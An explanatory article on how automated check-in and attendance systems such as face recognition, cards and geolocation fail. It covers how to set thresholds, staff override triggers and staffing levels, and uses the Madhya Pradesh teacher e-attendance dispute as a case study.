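# Manual override and staff fallback in automated check-in and attendance systems

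## How automated check-in works and how it fails

An automated check-in or attendance system registers who has arrived, or decides who may go in, without staff checking each person. Schools and universities use such systems to take attendance, employers to log working hours, welfare programmes to confirm who collected a benefit, and border agencies to let travellers through gates. The person may tap a card, scan a code, carry a phone that reports its position, or look into a camera. All of these methods fail for some people some of the time, and staff then have to decide themselves, whether for one person or for everyone on the site.

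Organisations adopt automated check-in mainly to save time and to stop people signing in for absent friends. Andrejevic and Selwyn, in *Facial recognition technology in schools*, describe LoopLearn, an Australian face recognition roll call. Estimates when it came to market, which were not measured results, put the saving at up to 2.5 hours of teacher time per week. Schools also find face recognition easy to install because they already hold named photographs of their pupils.

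### From enrolment to record

Automated check-in has five steps. At enrolment, the organisation links a person's name to an identifier that a machine can read. At capture, a device at the door reads the identifier when the person arrives. Software then compares the reading with the stored identifier, decides whether they match, and records the name, time and place.

Enrolling someone in a card system means recording a card number next to their name. The card reader picks up the number, the software looks for an exact match in its list, and the door opens or stays shut. The comparison is unambiguous, but it identifies the card, not the person holding it. Bukhori, Chook and colleagues (2026) point out in *Development of an Automated Student Attendance System Based on Real-Time Facial Recognition* that students can swap radio-tagged cards. Where students scan a code with their own phones, they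 can also share logins or scan a picture of the code from somewhere else, and an honest student without a connection cannot check in.

A location-based app checks whether a worker's phone is inside a boundary that the employer draws around the site. The phone estimates its position from satellite signals, nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts. Suppose the boundary is a circle with a radius of 100 metres and a worker stands at a loading bay 80 metres from the centre. If the phone's estimate is 30 metres too far out, the app refuses the clock-in. The employer can widen the radius to 150 metres, but then workers can also clock in from a café 130 metres from the centre. As with the card, the app checks the location of the phone, regardless of who is carrying it.

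One-to-one face verification checks whether a traveller is the person pictured in the passport they present by comparing their live face with the passport photograph. Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps in *Face Recognition* (2026). Software finds the face in the live picture, aligns it, and converts it into a list of numbers called a template. It does the same with the passport photograph, then compares the two templates to produce a similarity score. The system declares a match if the score is above a threshold, which the system's owner sets as a matter of policy.

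In one-to-many identification, the person presents only a face, without claiming an identity, and the software searches for a match among everyone enrolled. The classroom system that Bukhori and colleagues built works this way. A small computer checks the timetable and switches on the camera when a class is due. Once a sensor detects a student in range, a screen counts down three seconds and the camera takes a picture. A server finds the face, aligns it using 68 landmarks and converts it to 128 numbers, then measures their distance from each stored set. It returns the nearest name if the distance is below 0.45 and "Unknown" otherwise. The student sees the picture and the name on the monitor.

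### Recognition errors and the threshold

A false match occurs when the system mistakes one person for another. A false non-match occurs when it fails to recognise an enrolled person. A failure to capture occurs earlier, when the system gets no usable image, scan or signal to compare. Engineers quote rates for the first two. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the match threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that fall below it.

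A set of invented scores shows how the two rates depend on each other. Six enrolled people check in as themselves and score 93, 88, 81, 74, 66 and 52. Six others try to check in under someone else's name and score 69, 57, 44, 38, 27 and 15.

| Threshold | False non-matches (of 6) | False matches (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 2 | 0 |
| 80 | 3 | 0 |

No threshold eliminates both errors, because one impostor (69) scored higher than two of the genuine people (66 and 52). Raising the threshold from 70 to 80 stops no more impostors here and turns away one more genuine person. A better camera or algorithm can separate the two groups of scores, whereas the threshold only determines which error is more common. Staff who adjust it also need to know whether a higher or lower number is stricter. The 0.45 in the Malaysian classroom system is a distance, so a lower number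 is stricter.

Bukhori and colleagues tested that system on ten enrolled students and ten who were not enrolled, with five attempts each. It identified the enrolled students correctly in all 50 attempts. In 8 of the other 50, it matched an outsider to somebody on the list, a false match rate of 16% per search. The paper calls these instances rare, which seems an understatement for about one attempt in six. Finding no misses among the enrolled students doesn't rule out a true miss rate of nearly 6%, even if all 50 attempts had been independent, and these came from only ten people, whose enrolment pictures the researchers had checked for blur and bad lighting. A stricter cut-off would have removed some of the eight false matches but would probably have caused some false absences.

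Some systems check the quality of an image before comparing it, and ask the person to try again if it is poor. Grother shows that very small face images, of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high similarity scores between different people. When a quality check rejects such an image, the result is a failure to capture, which the person at the camera notices at once, instead of a false match that probably nobody would have noticed.

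### Error rates in tests and on site

NIST tests one-to-one and one-to-many recognition separately. In 2020 it reported that false non-match rates had fallen from about 10% to below 1% in roughly two years, at a threshold allowing one false match per million comparisons. More than 350 algorithms have now gone through the one-to-one test. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade report on the March 2026 edition, the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs had a false non-match rate of 1.08% at the same threshold. At that rate, it fails to match about one genuine traveller in 93.

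In one-to-many searches, NIST counts a miss when the right person is in the database but the search does not return them with a score at or above the threshold. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, on the March 2025 update, gives a lowest miss rate of 0.07%, for an algorithm from the Japanese firm NEC searching 12 million police photographs, but does not give the threshold. Another company, Keyless, ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches with webcam images. That test applied no threshold, so every search returned a candidate, and the figure is of little use to a school that must also reject strangers. In August 2026 the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in most of the latest one-to-many scenarios, with over 40% fewer errors on visa and border images than its 2025 entry, but it gave no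 absolute rates.

These figures come from testing particular algorithms on stored photographs, so they don't count people whose picture a gate camera never gets. Grother describes a "capture envelope" within which face recognition can be expected to work, with limits on pose, light, blur, resolution and anything that covers the face. His example allows the head to turn about 5 degrees to either side and tip about 5 degrees up or down, so a pupil looking at a desk is well outside it. Both error rates rise as the head turns, so a bad angle can produce a wrong name as well as no name. The best algorithms now tolerate far larger angles. In a 2026 demonstration, Grother's own portrait from 2004 came up first among 12 million people when the search picture showed him turned by 90 degrees. But the demonstration covered only one man and ten algorithms, and many sites run older software. The classroom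 system above, for example, uses a face model published in 2016.

Cameras and their surroundings also cause errors. Andrejevic and Selwyn describe poor light and shadow as a persistent problem. In 2021 Grother listed how a NIST simulation of airport departure gates differed from real gates, and noted that cameras trade speed against image quality and operate in different surroundings. He expected real passport photographs to give better accuracy than the images NIST had used, but he also expected more missed matches among fast-growing children. NIST had no pictures of children under 12.

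Schools should probably worry most about age. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males when it searched for people whose enrolment photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Most pupils spend less than ten years at a school, so these rates overstate the problem for recent photographs, but they show the risk of never renewing them.

False matches also depend on who is on the list. People in a class are more alike than those in a benchmark database, because they are the same age, often come from one region, and include siblings. Identical twins commonly match each other. Grother tested one algorithm at a fixed threshold meant to give one false match in 33,000 comparisons, and found rates between young men of the same region that ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550. In a search, the chance of a false match grows with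 the length of the list. If each comparison has a false match rate *f* and the list holds *N* people, the chance that a stranger matches somebody is roughly 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, assuming that the comparisons are independent. For a site with 500 people on its list, that is 2% at the lower rate and 28% at the higher one. A site that searches 500 faces therefore needs a stricter threshold than one that checks a single passport, and will get more false non-matches as a result.

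### Failures that have nothing to do with recognition

A system can recognise everybody correctly and still produce a wrong register. If a class moves to another hour and nobody updates the timetable, a camera that depends on the timetable won't switch on for the class. A reader at the wrong door may log people into the wrong building.

When a reader loses its connection, the installer's settings determine whether it rejects everyone or keeps working from a stored list. That list may be days old, so the reader may reject new employees and admit dismissed ones. Readers that keep working queue their records and upload them when the connection returns. If someone resets the device first, or the upload fails without an alarm, the records never reach the central database. Two weeks later, the payroll office may find no arrival recorded for a worker who saw a green light, and neither has reason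 to suspect the reader until they discuss the discrepancy.

A total outage, from a power cut or a failed server, is much easier to notice because it stops everyone at once and a queue forms within minutes.

| Failure | Result | Who bears the cost | Can anyone on site see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False non-match at a gate | Person refused, then a queue | The person and those behind | Yes, at once |
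| False non-match by a classroom camera | False absence | The student | Only if someone checks the register against the room |
| False match | False presence for the person named, or entry for a stranger | The organisation, sometimes the person named | Rarely, unless a screen shows the name |
| Failure to capture | Person refused, or false absence | The person | Yes at a gate, no where people simply walk past |
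| Borrowed card or shared code | False presence | The organisation | Only by looking at the holder or counting heads |
| Wrong phone location | False absence or false presence | The worker or the employer | The worker may, on the phone |
| Lost connection, no stored list | People refused, a queue | Everyone arriving | Yes |
| Record stuck in the device | False absence | The person, often weeks later | No |
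| Total outage | A queue and no records | Everyone | Yes |

A false match between two students in the same class can cause two errors. If the camera mistakes Ana for Bea, who is at home, the system marks Bea present and Ana absent. The total is still correct, so a headcount won't reveal the mistake. Either error is serious in a fire, because the fire brigade may search for Bea while nobody looks for Ana.

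The organisation sets the threshold and bears most of the harm when it is lax, but a strict threshold mostly hurts the people checking in. An owner who hears about fraud but never about students wrongly marked absent has a reason to keep tightening the threshold.

### Three forms of takeover

A manual override changes the result for one person while the system keeps working for everyone else. For example, an officer compares a traveller rejected by the gate with her passport photo and lets her through, or a teacher changes a pupil's record from absent to present after seeing the pupil in class. An override depends on somebody noticing the error, so it mostly corrects obvious failures. It also depends on the accuracy of the human check, and people make mistakes too when they match a stranger to a photograph.

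In a roll call, staff call or check each name on a list of the people expected. This takes longer, but it includes people nobody has complained about, so it can find the stuck record, the borrowed card and the mix-up between Ana and Bea, as long as the person calling the names knows the faces or checks them. Staff can also run a roll call while the machine is working normally. For example, a teacher can call the names and compare the results with the camera's list.

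Fallback is the procedure for a whole site when the machine is unusable or staff have switched it off. It may be a roll call in every room, a paper register at the entrance, or officers at desks in place of gates. Unlike an override, it requires staff time for every arrival and a list of names stored outside the failed system.

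## Choosing when staff take over, and how many staff that needs

Staff cannot watch every check-in, so a site has to decide in advance which events require them to step in. There are seven practical triggers: the machine rejects someone, someone tries repeatedly, a score falls close to the threshold, someone complains, a headcount doesn't match the record, a queue passes a set limit, or the system goes down. Each trigger catches some errors, misses others, and adds to the work at the door.

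### Triggers that involve one person

Refusal by the machine is the easiest trigger to set up. The gate stays shut or the screen shows "Unknown", and the person goes to a member of staff. This covers false non-matches, dead cards and failures to capture at a gate. It also sends staff every stranger the machine correctly refuses, so staffing estimates have to include them.

Refusals help less where people walk past a camera without stopping. *Automated Attendee Recognition System for Large-Scale Social Events or Conference Gathering* (Motwani, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for weddings and conferences that tries to address this. A camera stands four metres in front of the entrance, and if the software cannot match a face, it sends an alert with the person's picture to an official at the door. The alert can take up to 10 seconds, but people walking at a normal pace cover four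 metres in about three, so a guest may well be inside before the official sees the picture. Someone hidden behind a taller guest does not set off an alert.

Most people who fail once will try again, and a site can allow this before it calls staff. Suppose the first attempt fails for 28 people in a morning and each retry works for half of those left. One retry cuts the number who need staff to 14, and a second cuts it to 7. The real gain is probably smaller, because someone with an outdated photograph tends to fail every time. Retries also help impostors. A stranger with a 1% chance of matching somebody on each search has nearly a 3% chance over three searches, if the searches are independent. At the 16% rate in the Malaysian classroom test, the chance over three searches would be 41%.

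For the PIN or similar secret that unlocks a login device, NIST allows at most 10 consecutive failures before the user must switch to another device. Ten is far too many at a gate where people are waiting, and two or three seems a better limit. Any limit is harder to enforce in one-to-many identification, partly because the person has not given a name, so the software has no account to count failures against. *Defining Security Limits in Biometrics* (Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues, 2025) notes that one-to-one systems often restrict attempts, whereas identification systems are left open to attackers who keep trying. The software can instead count failures at one camera within a minute or so, or a guard can watch for people who keep coming back.

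A site can also send borderline cases to staff. With the invented scores behind the threshold table, for example, the machine could accept anyone above 75, refuse anyone below 60 and send the rest to staff. Staff would then check two genuine people, who scored 74 and 66, and the impostor, who scored 69. If they judged all three correctly, the only remaining error would be refusing the genuine person who scored 52, which is a better result than any single threshold achieved.

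This trigger misses false matches with high scores, such as when one identical twin is mistaken for the other. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) tests a classifier that doesn't rely on the score alone to predict whether the top result of a search belongs to someone enrolled. It gave usable results with four face matchers, including on pictures degraded by blur, low resolution or sunglasses. The classifier was intended for criminal investigations, though, so a crowded entrance would be a new setting for it.

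Complaints can reveal errors that the scores don't show. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) includes a survey of 80 volunteers, 73 of whom had used face recognition. Of those 73, 81% said that a system had failed to recognise them at least once, and 48% said that one had mistaken them for someone else. This suggests that many users notice errors, though the figures cover all their past use and so are not error rates.

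People mostly complain about errors that hurt them. In The Free Press Journal's *Teachers Face E-Attendance Glitches And Salaries At Risk*, a teachers' association official in Madhya Pradesh, India, describes an employee who was at school and had passed the face check. The app placed the employee about 2,165 metres away and recorded no attendance for two days in a row. A head teacher with the power to act on complaints could have corrected the record on the first morning. But students have no reason to complain when the system wrongly marks them present, and they cannot know about an error if they never see the register.

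### Triggers that involve the whole site

A headcount compares the number of people in the room with the number on the record. The recorded total equals the number of people present, minus those wrongly marked absent, plus those wrongly marked present. A large gap is easy to spot. *Teachers protest glitchy facial recognition system, demand biometric alternative for attendance*, in The New Indian Express, quotes a headmaster in Hyderabad who said actual attendance was 88% on a day when the system showed 44%.

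Counting takes little time if a teacher is already in the room. Jagran Josh's *West Bengal Schools to Test AI-Based Facial Recognition System for Student Attendance* describes a planned trial in 100 schools, in which the teacher photographs the class and an app builds the register from the photo. The teacher could compare the number of names with the number of pupils in a few seconds. But the totals would still match if the app marked one pupil wrongly absent and another wrongly present, as when the camera mistook Ana for Bea.

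A false match raises no alarm, because the gate opens and the record looks like any other. Sometimes staff can see the error on a screen. In *Faulty facial tech encroaching on class time*, from The New Indian Express, an anonymous teacher describes an attendance app that uploaded pictures of absent students. Without such a display, staff have to check the record independently of the machine, either by taking a headcount or by comparing a sample of names with the people in the room.

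Sampling finds errors slowly when they are rare. Suppose 1% of the entries marked present are false. A staff member who checks 50 random entries a day has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false entry on the first day, since 1 − 0.99^50 = 0.395. Over five days and 250 entries, the chance rises to 92%. That is enough to detect a problem with the system, but most of the false entries will stay in the record.

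A queue limit lets staff take over from a machine that works but is too slow. In The Hans India's *Hyderabad*, teachers estimate that a manual register takes 5 to 10 minutes and the face recognition app takes 20 to 25. A sensible limit for a class is the time a roll call would take, because an app that hasn't finished after 10 minutes is slower than paper. If 950 people arrive at an entrance in 20 minutes, about 48 come each minute. Gates that pass only 40 a minute fall behind by 7 or 8 people every minute, so the queue reaches 50 in about seven minutes. A queue limit is useless for a classroom camera, because nobody queues, and a long queue may just mean that three buses arrived together. At borders, queues can lead officers to suspend some checks.

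An outage trigger should cover partial failures as well as complete ones. If those 950 people use five doors equally, each door should record nine or ten arrivals a minute, so two minutes without a record at the busiest time should prompt staff to check the door. This won't detect a reader that opens the door but fails to upload its records, so someone also has to compare the device's records with the central database, preferably on the same day. In Haryana's Nuh district, which has 835 face recognition devices for 898 government schools, officials review the data every 15 days, according to Panigrahi's *Nuh*. A review at that interval can identify schools that don't use their devices, but it comes too late to establish whether a particular teacher arrived on a given day.

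### How a long list multiplies false matches

A false match rate *f* that is harmless in a single comparison can be serious when the system searches a list of *N* people, because a stranger's chance of matching someone on the list is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* approximates this as *N* × *f*, which works only when *f* is much smaller than 1/*N*. The table applies the full formula to a list of 1,000 people and assumes 20 unenrolled visitors a day.

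| False match rate per comparison | Chance that a visitor matches somebody | False matches per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) | 1% | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | 63% | 12.6 |

NIST has used both of the weaker rates as requirements for login systems. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, a revision of the guidance tightened the required rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A product that meets the tighter requirement may be adequate for checking one person against one photograph, but it would still admit nearly one visitor in ten at a site that searches 1,000 faces.

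Airport figures show a similar gap. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000 for one-to-one checks, which compare travellers with their documents. The rate is 3 in 1,000 for its one-to-many checks, which compare each traveller with everyone expected at the airport that day.

The formula assumes that a visitor is equally likely to match anyone on the list, which is rarely true. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) cites false positive rates that differ between demographic groups by up to 10 or even 100 times. NIST corrects for this by multiplying the number of people in each group by the visitor's false match rate against that group, then adding the results. Suppose a teenage boy visits a school where 900 of the enrolled people each have a 0.00001 chance of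 falsely matching him, and 100 boys his age each have a 0.0005 chance. His chance of a false match is nearly 6%, compared with 1% if everyone matched him at the lower rate, and most of it comes from the 100 boys.

NIST also warns that a significant minority of algorithms don't search this way. Some hold the false positive rate constant as the list grows. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor for a one-to-many rate measured on a list about as long as the site's own.

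Some products build the calculation into the score. According to *Comparison Scores*, documentation from the face recognition vendor Aware, a score of *s* corresponds to a false match rate of 10^−*s*, and the chance of a false match is roughly the length of the list divided by 10^*s*. For 1,000 people, a score of 5 gives 1% and a score of 6 gives 0.1%. A site could accept scores above 6 automatically and have staff check those between 5 and 6. These percentages are better read as the chance that a stranger would score that high against somebody on the list. Aware presents them as the likelihood that an accepted match is false, but that also depends on how many strangers turn up.

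Enrolled people can match each other too. Durbet and colleagues call this the biometric birthday problem, after the puzzle about how likely two people in a group are to share a birthday. A list of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, so even at a false match rate of 0.00001, about five pairs would match. The site can find these pairs before opening day by comparing all the enrolment photographs with one another, and then require the ten or so people involved to show a card as well.

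### A worked example of staffing

The figures in this example are illustrative. A site has 1,000 people enrolled, and 950 of them arrive on a given morning. The camera fails to capture 1% of the arrivals, or 9.5 people on average. Of the remaining 940.5, the software fails to recognise 2%, or 18.8 people. Staff therefore take over about 28 check-ins that morning.

If each takeover lasts 90 seconds, the morning needs about 42 minutes of staff time. Everyone arrives within 20 minutes, so two staff can provide only 40 minutes and the site needs three. Three can handle up to 40 people in that time. If failures are independent, more than 40 people will need help on roughly one morning in a hundred. But failures tend to cluster, for instance when low sun shines into a camera, so such mornings will probably be more common.

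Arrivals also cluster. If half the people come in one five-minute burst, about 14 of them need staff to take over, which is 21 minutes of work. Three staff can do 15 minutes of it during the burst, and the last person waits about two minutes more. The 20 unenrolled visitors from the previous table would raise the total for all arrivals to 48 people and 72 minutes of work, which needs four staff.

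The result depends heavily on the 90 seconds per takeover. At 30 seconds, one person could handle the original 28. At three minutes, the site would need five people.

If staff never take over and the system marks everyone it misses as absent, 28 false absences a day become about 5,400 over a school year of 190 days. That is an average of between five and six for each person who attends, but someone whose photograph no longer looks like them may have dozens.

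### What measured failure rates would require

Tests of real equipment have produced failure rates both below and well above the example's 3%. Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) describes an evaluation of the units TSA officers use to check identity documents. Face capture and face matching each worked more than 99% of the time, and the lowest matching rate for any group was 98%. The whole check averaged 23 seconds per person.

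Equipment that runs without an operator does worse. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests such equipment at events it calls rallies. In 2021 it tested 50 combinations of cameras and algorithms on 601 volunteers, allowing less than five seconds per person. According to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*, an average of 95% were correctly identified without masks and 86% with them. According to its *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching*, the 2022 results showed that the technology was very close to letting airports process people in small groups, although some image-capture systems still had room for improvement.

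A TSA prototype for trusted travellers matched faces well once it had detected them, but it detected a face only 88% to 97% of the time, according to ExecutiveGov. TSA responded by adding a manual photo capture step, so a site with this problem may need staff to retake pictures more than to compare faces.

The table shows how many staff each system would need in the example, where 950 people arrive in 20 minutes and each person the system fails to identify takes 90 seconds of staff time.

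| System | Not identified | Takeovers | Staff minutes | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 3% | 28 | 42 | 3 |
| TSA document units (Nextgov/FCW) | Under 2% | Under 19 | Under 29 | 2 at most |
| 2021 rally average, no masks (Biometric Update) | 5% | 48 | 71 | 4 |
| 2021 rally average, masks (Biometric Update) | 14% | 133 | 200 | 10 |
| TSA prototype, face detection only (ExecutiveGov) | 3–12% | 29–114 | 43–171 | 3–9 |
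| Event attendance trial (Motwani and colleagues) | 10% | 95 | 143 | 8 |

The last row uses the 90% overall accuracy that Motwani and colleagues report, but it is hard to estimate staffing from their trial. They enrolled 100 people and filmed them walking across an office campus ten days later. The system detected people 100% of the time when one person was in the frame, but only 90.34% of the time when there were several. The paper also reports 97% accuracy in identifying an attendee, which would bring the requirement back to three staff. It doesn't give the number of attempts for most of these figures, and the figure for people in caps is based on one person.

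The 90.34% is also measured per video frame. A guest stays in view for six to eight seconds, so the software has many chances to recognise someone it missed at first, and its success rate per guest may be higher. But the videos included people who were not enrolled, and the paper gives no false match rate. If some of the errors were wrong names, the official at the door would receive fewer alerts than the table suggests, and the attendance list would wrongly mark more people as present.

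### Setting the triggers by the cost of an error

A check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the value of the time spent checking. If a false absence leads to ten minutes of phone calls, a 90-second check is worth making when the chance of an error is above 15%. If the false absence costs someone eight hours' pay, the threshold is about 0.3%.

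In a school register, a false absence worries parents and may count against the pupil, while a false presence can mean that nobody looks for a missing child. Both justify a quick check in class. In the worked example, 50 people are really absent and the system wrongly adds 28, so about 36% of its absence marks are false, well above 15%. A teacher can call only the names marked absent, which would be two or three in a class of 30, and correct the register when someone answers. The teacher then counts heads. Because the false absences have been corrected, they no longer cancel out false presences in the total, so if the register shows more pupils present than the teacher counts, the difference is the number wrongly marked present. This would also resolve the mix-up between Ana and Bea. Ana answers to her name, the corrected register shows one pupil more than the headcount, and the teacher finds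 that Bea is missing.

When a payroll clock makes a mistake, the worker loses pay for a false absence and the employer pays for a false presence. Several Indian states have increased what workers stand to lose. The Free Press Journal reports that teachers in Madhya Pradesh lose a day's salary if they have no online attendance mark for that day. In Karnataka, according to Asianet Newsable's *Teacher Attendance*, teachers must check in twice a day by face and location, and they lose a day of leave if they check in late. In Telangana, where the Hyderabad headmaster complained that attendance figures were half their true level, some district officials now want to use the same technology to determine teachers' pay. ETV Bharat's *ఫేషియల్ రికగ్నిషన్ సిస్టమ్తో అటెండెన్స్* (2026) says that they issued instructions to do so without a written order from the state's school education directorate.

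An employer that bases pay on attendance records should check for errors without waiting for complaints. If someone on the day's rota has no record, the system should alert both the worker and a supervisor that same day, while colleagues still remember who was there. To catch false clock-ins, the employer should occasionally count the people on shift without warning, since a worker who clocks in for a friend won't report it.

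At a secure door, a false match may let in an intruder, whereas a false non-match usually delays an employee by a minute or two. The site should choose a strict threshold, allow few retries, and have a guard check anyone whose score barely passes. These measures require more staff. If the stricter threshold raises false non-matches from 2% to 4%, takeovers in the worked example rise from 28 to 47, and the staff needed from three to four. If a long queue forms, the site should bring in more guards and never lower the threshold. During an outage, the door should stay closed to arrivals until a guard has checked them.

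The priorities are reversed for a fire-evacuation count, because leaving someone trapped after a false absence is even worse than searching needlessly for someone who is safe at home. The fire alarm should therefore trigger a roll call at the assembly point, however well the machine worked that morning. Wardens still need a good list to call from, and without staff taking over at the door, the example's list would omit 28 people who are in the building. It would also include people who had already gone home unless the system records departures reliably. In Nuh, officials told Panigrahi that they had found discrepancies in the departure records.

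## Deciding whether the override belongs inside the system

When a trigger alerts staff to a check-in error, their correction can go inside the attendance system or outside it. With a built-in override, staff enter their decision in the system, which stores it and opens the gate or changes the register. With an outside override, they record the decision elsewhere, usually in a paper register. The choice matters most where another office later uses the attendance record to pay people or admit them to an exam, because that office may never see the paper register.

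### The case for a built-in override

Suppose a time clock marks a warehouse worker absent by mistake. With a built-in override, a supervisor opens the worker's entry, changes it to "present" and gives a reason. The software keeps the original result and records the correction, the supervisor's name and the time. Payroll then pays the worker from the corrected entry. If the supervisor writes a paper note instead, someone has to find it, believe it and copy it into the pay system, and the worker loses a day's pay if any of those steps fails.

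The argument is strongest where officials accept only the digital record. According to ETV Bharat, the school education directorate in Madhya Pradesh ordered officials in June 2026 to prepare teachers' pay bills only after checking them against its attendance app. A principal who passed a bill without matching attendance faced disciplinary action. Under that rule, a teacher could go unpaid even if a head teacher's signature on a paper register proved she had been at work.

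A built-in override also settles who may overrule the machine. The employer gives that power to named accounts, so a guard who has it takes no personal risk by letting someone in, and other guards know whom to call. If the log shows that 40 of a month's 50 corrections came from one of five doors, the camera at that door probably needs attention. Paper registers could show the same pattern, but someone would have to collect them and count the corrections.

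### The case for an outside override

A paper register needs no electricity, network or password, so staff can still use it when the whole system is down. It also lets them record things the designer didn't anticipate. The Free Press Journal's *E-Attendance App Glitches; Salaries Of Guest Teachers Unpaid For 5 Months* (2026) describes an attendance calendar in Madhya Pradesh that had 30 days in January and left out a local holiday on the 14th. In districts with a by-election holiday in December, guest teachers lost that day's pay. A head teacher can add a missing date to a paper register, but not with an override that only changes "absent" to "present".

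Weather is just as hard to design for. During heavy rain in August 2026, the state's education department told teachers not to cross swollen rivers to mark their attendance, and to tell their principals if they couldn't reach school, according to the Free Press Journal's *MP Teachers*.

An outside record can also expose a false entry in the system. The Free Press Journal's *MP Teachers Accused Of Faking E-Attendance Using Pre-Recorded Videos* reports complaints that absent teachers had colleagues show the app videos recorded earlier at the school. In Singrauli district, officials inspected a primary school by video call. A guest teacher was absent and had not signed the paper register, but the education portal showed him present on all three days in question. The district education officer suspended him. If the school had kept attendance only in the app, the inspectors could still have seen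 during the call that he was missing, but they would have had less evidence for the other days.

This works only if different people control the two records. A colleague who would hold up a video for an absent friend could also sign the register for him. A paper register is useless as a check unless someone compares it with the app, and the inspectors in Singrauli did so only after they had a reason to look.

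### Madhya Pradesh, where the app became the only route

The government of Madhya Pradesh has been arguing with its teachers since 2025 about whether the override belongs inside the attendance system. LiveLaw reports that a circular of 20 June 2025 and a later order made the mobile app Humare Shikshak ("Our Teachers") the only way for teachers to record attendance. Teachers must mark their arrival and departure in the app, which checks their face and location.

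The Hitavada's *Teachers’ e-attendance dispute reaches MP HC* (2025) reports that 28 teachers challenged the rule in the state's High Court, asking to use either biometric machines or the old employee register. Many did not own good smartphones, and they complained of weak reception, server faults and failed face matches. The court ordered each teacher to state on affidavit whether they had tried to use the app and failed because there was no network.

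That is difficult to prove, because a phone without a connection sends nothing to the server. An app could store the time of each failed attempt on the phone and upload it later, which would give the teacher some evidence besides her own word.

The court has mostly left the problem to the department. According to the Free Press Journal's *MP News*, it declined in one case to interfere with a system that it said ensured transparency, while the 28 teachers' case was still pending. In the Madhya Pradesh High Court's *Sunil Kumar Singh Versus The State of Madhya Pradesh and Others* (2025), another petitioner withdrew his case. The judges noted that he could take the teachers' problems to the authority he had sued, which would then have to decide on them "as expeditiously as possible".

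The teacher whom the app placed two kilometres from school in June 2026 therefore had few options and stood to lose two days' pay. Colleagues could see the teacher was at work, but the press reports describe nothing the head could change in the app. The principal who handled pay for the local cluster of schools risked punishment for making an exception. A teachers' union asked for corrected school locations and another way to record attendance until the app worked properly.

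By contrast, the department ordered action in July against cluster principals who had processed pay bills without 100% compliance, although by its own figures only about 90% of teachers were using the app. In August it stopped teachers from marking attendance on its website, after reports that some had used fake locations there. The department had good reason to do this, but the change left honest teachers with no other digital way to mark attendance when the app failed.

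The app soon failed. The Free Press Journal's *Teachers Stuck At Schools As Humare Shikshak App Glitches On Logout* reports that teachers across the state could not log out one Thursday in August, and some stayed after hours for fear of breaking a new six-hour rule. The newspaper suggests that extra traffic from the closed website may have contributed. Schools then received a message that the system would log out everyone who had logged in that morning.

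In September the commissioner of public instruction, Abhishek Singh, told district officers that a missing mark caused by a technical fault did not count as absence and was no reason to withhold pay (Amar Ujala, 2026, *शिक्षकों को बड़ी राहत*). When a teacher appears to be absent, the cluster principal now has to ask for an explanation in writing and decide based on the reply and the available facts. This is an outside override, because a person decides using evidence that is not in the app. Pay now continues until someone finds that the teacher was absent, whereas under the June order the teacher went unpaid until someone accepted that the app was wrong.

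Singh said that about 99% of teachers were using the app by then, but even that would leave the principals with plenty of work. If a random 1% of marks were missing each day, about 22% of teachers would have at least one gap in a month of 25 working days (1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 0.22). At July's rate of 90%, about 93% of teachers would. The gaps probably fall mostly on the same teachers in places with poor reception, so fewer teachers would have gaps, but they would have them repeatedly.

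Singh's instruction did not end the dispute. In October the union asked the department to accept the school's paper register, certified by the head, whenever the app, network or server failed, according to Amar Ujala. By mid-November the state was again preparing to base pay on the app, and unions were threatening to uninstall it. The Free Press Journal's *No Penalty On Paper, Salary Threats On Ground* found that districts were ignoring the department's assurances. Officials in Bhopal and Shivpuri still tied pay to the app. In Chhatarpur, a primary school teacher was suspended on 25 November, partly for failing to mark attendance in the app, though the order also alleged irregular attendance and negligence. An override is of little use to a teacher unless the official who processes her pay accepts it.

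### Single errors and total failures

The cases from Madhya Pradesh only partly fit a rule of using built-in overrides for single errors and outside overrides for total failures.

| Situation | Built-in override | Outside override |
|---|---|---|
| The app places one teacher two kilometres away | Works if the head can change the entry | Works only if the pay office accepts it |
| Nobody can log out, but the servers still run | Corrects everyone at once | Slow, because every school must send in its times |
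| A school has no network | Fails unless the device can store the correction | Works, but someone must enter it later |
| The calendar lacks a day or a holiday | Fails unless staff can edit the calendar | Works if the pay office accepts it |
| A teacher shows the app an old video | Corrects the entry once someone has noticed | May reveal the fraud |

The department could correct the statewide logout failure centrally because it still had the morning's logins. But automatic logouts can't show who went home at noon, so some of the corrected records may have been false. A built-in override would have been the natural remedy for the wrong location, which was a single error, but no one at the school seems to have had one.

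A built-in override is quicker and safer than paper if the system can still accept a correction and the office that uses the record will see it. If the system can't accept the correction, staff need paper, and the organisation has to decide beforehand how far it will rely on the paper record. Most sites will need both. For example, a head teacher could sign a paper register every day and enter corrections in the app when it works. The paper then supports each correction and covers the days when the app is down.

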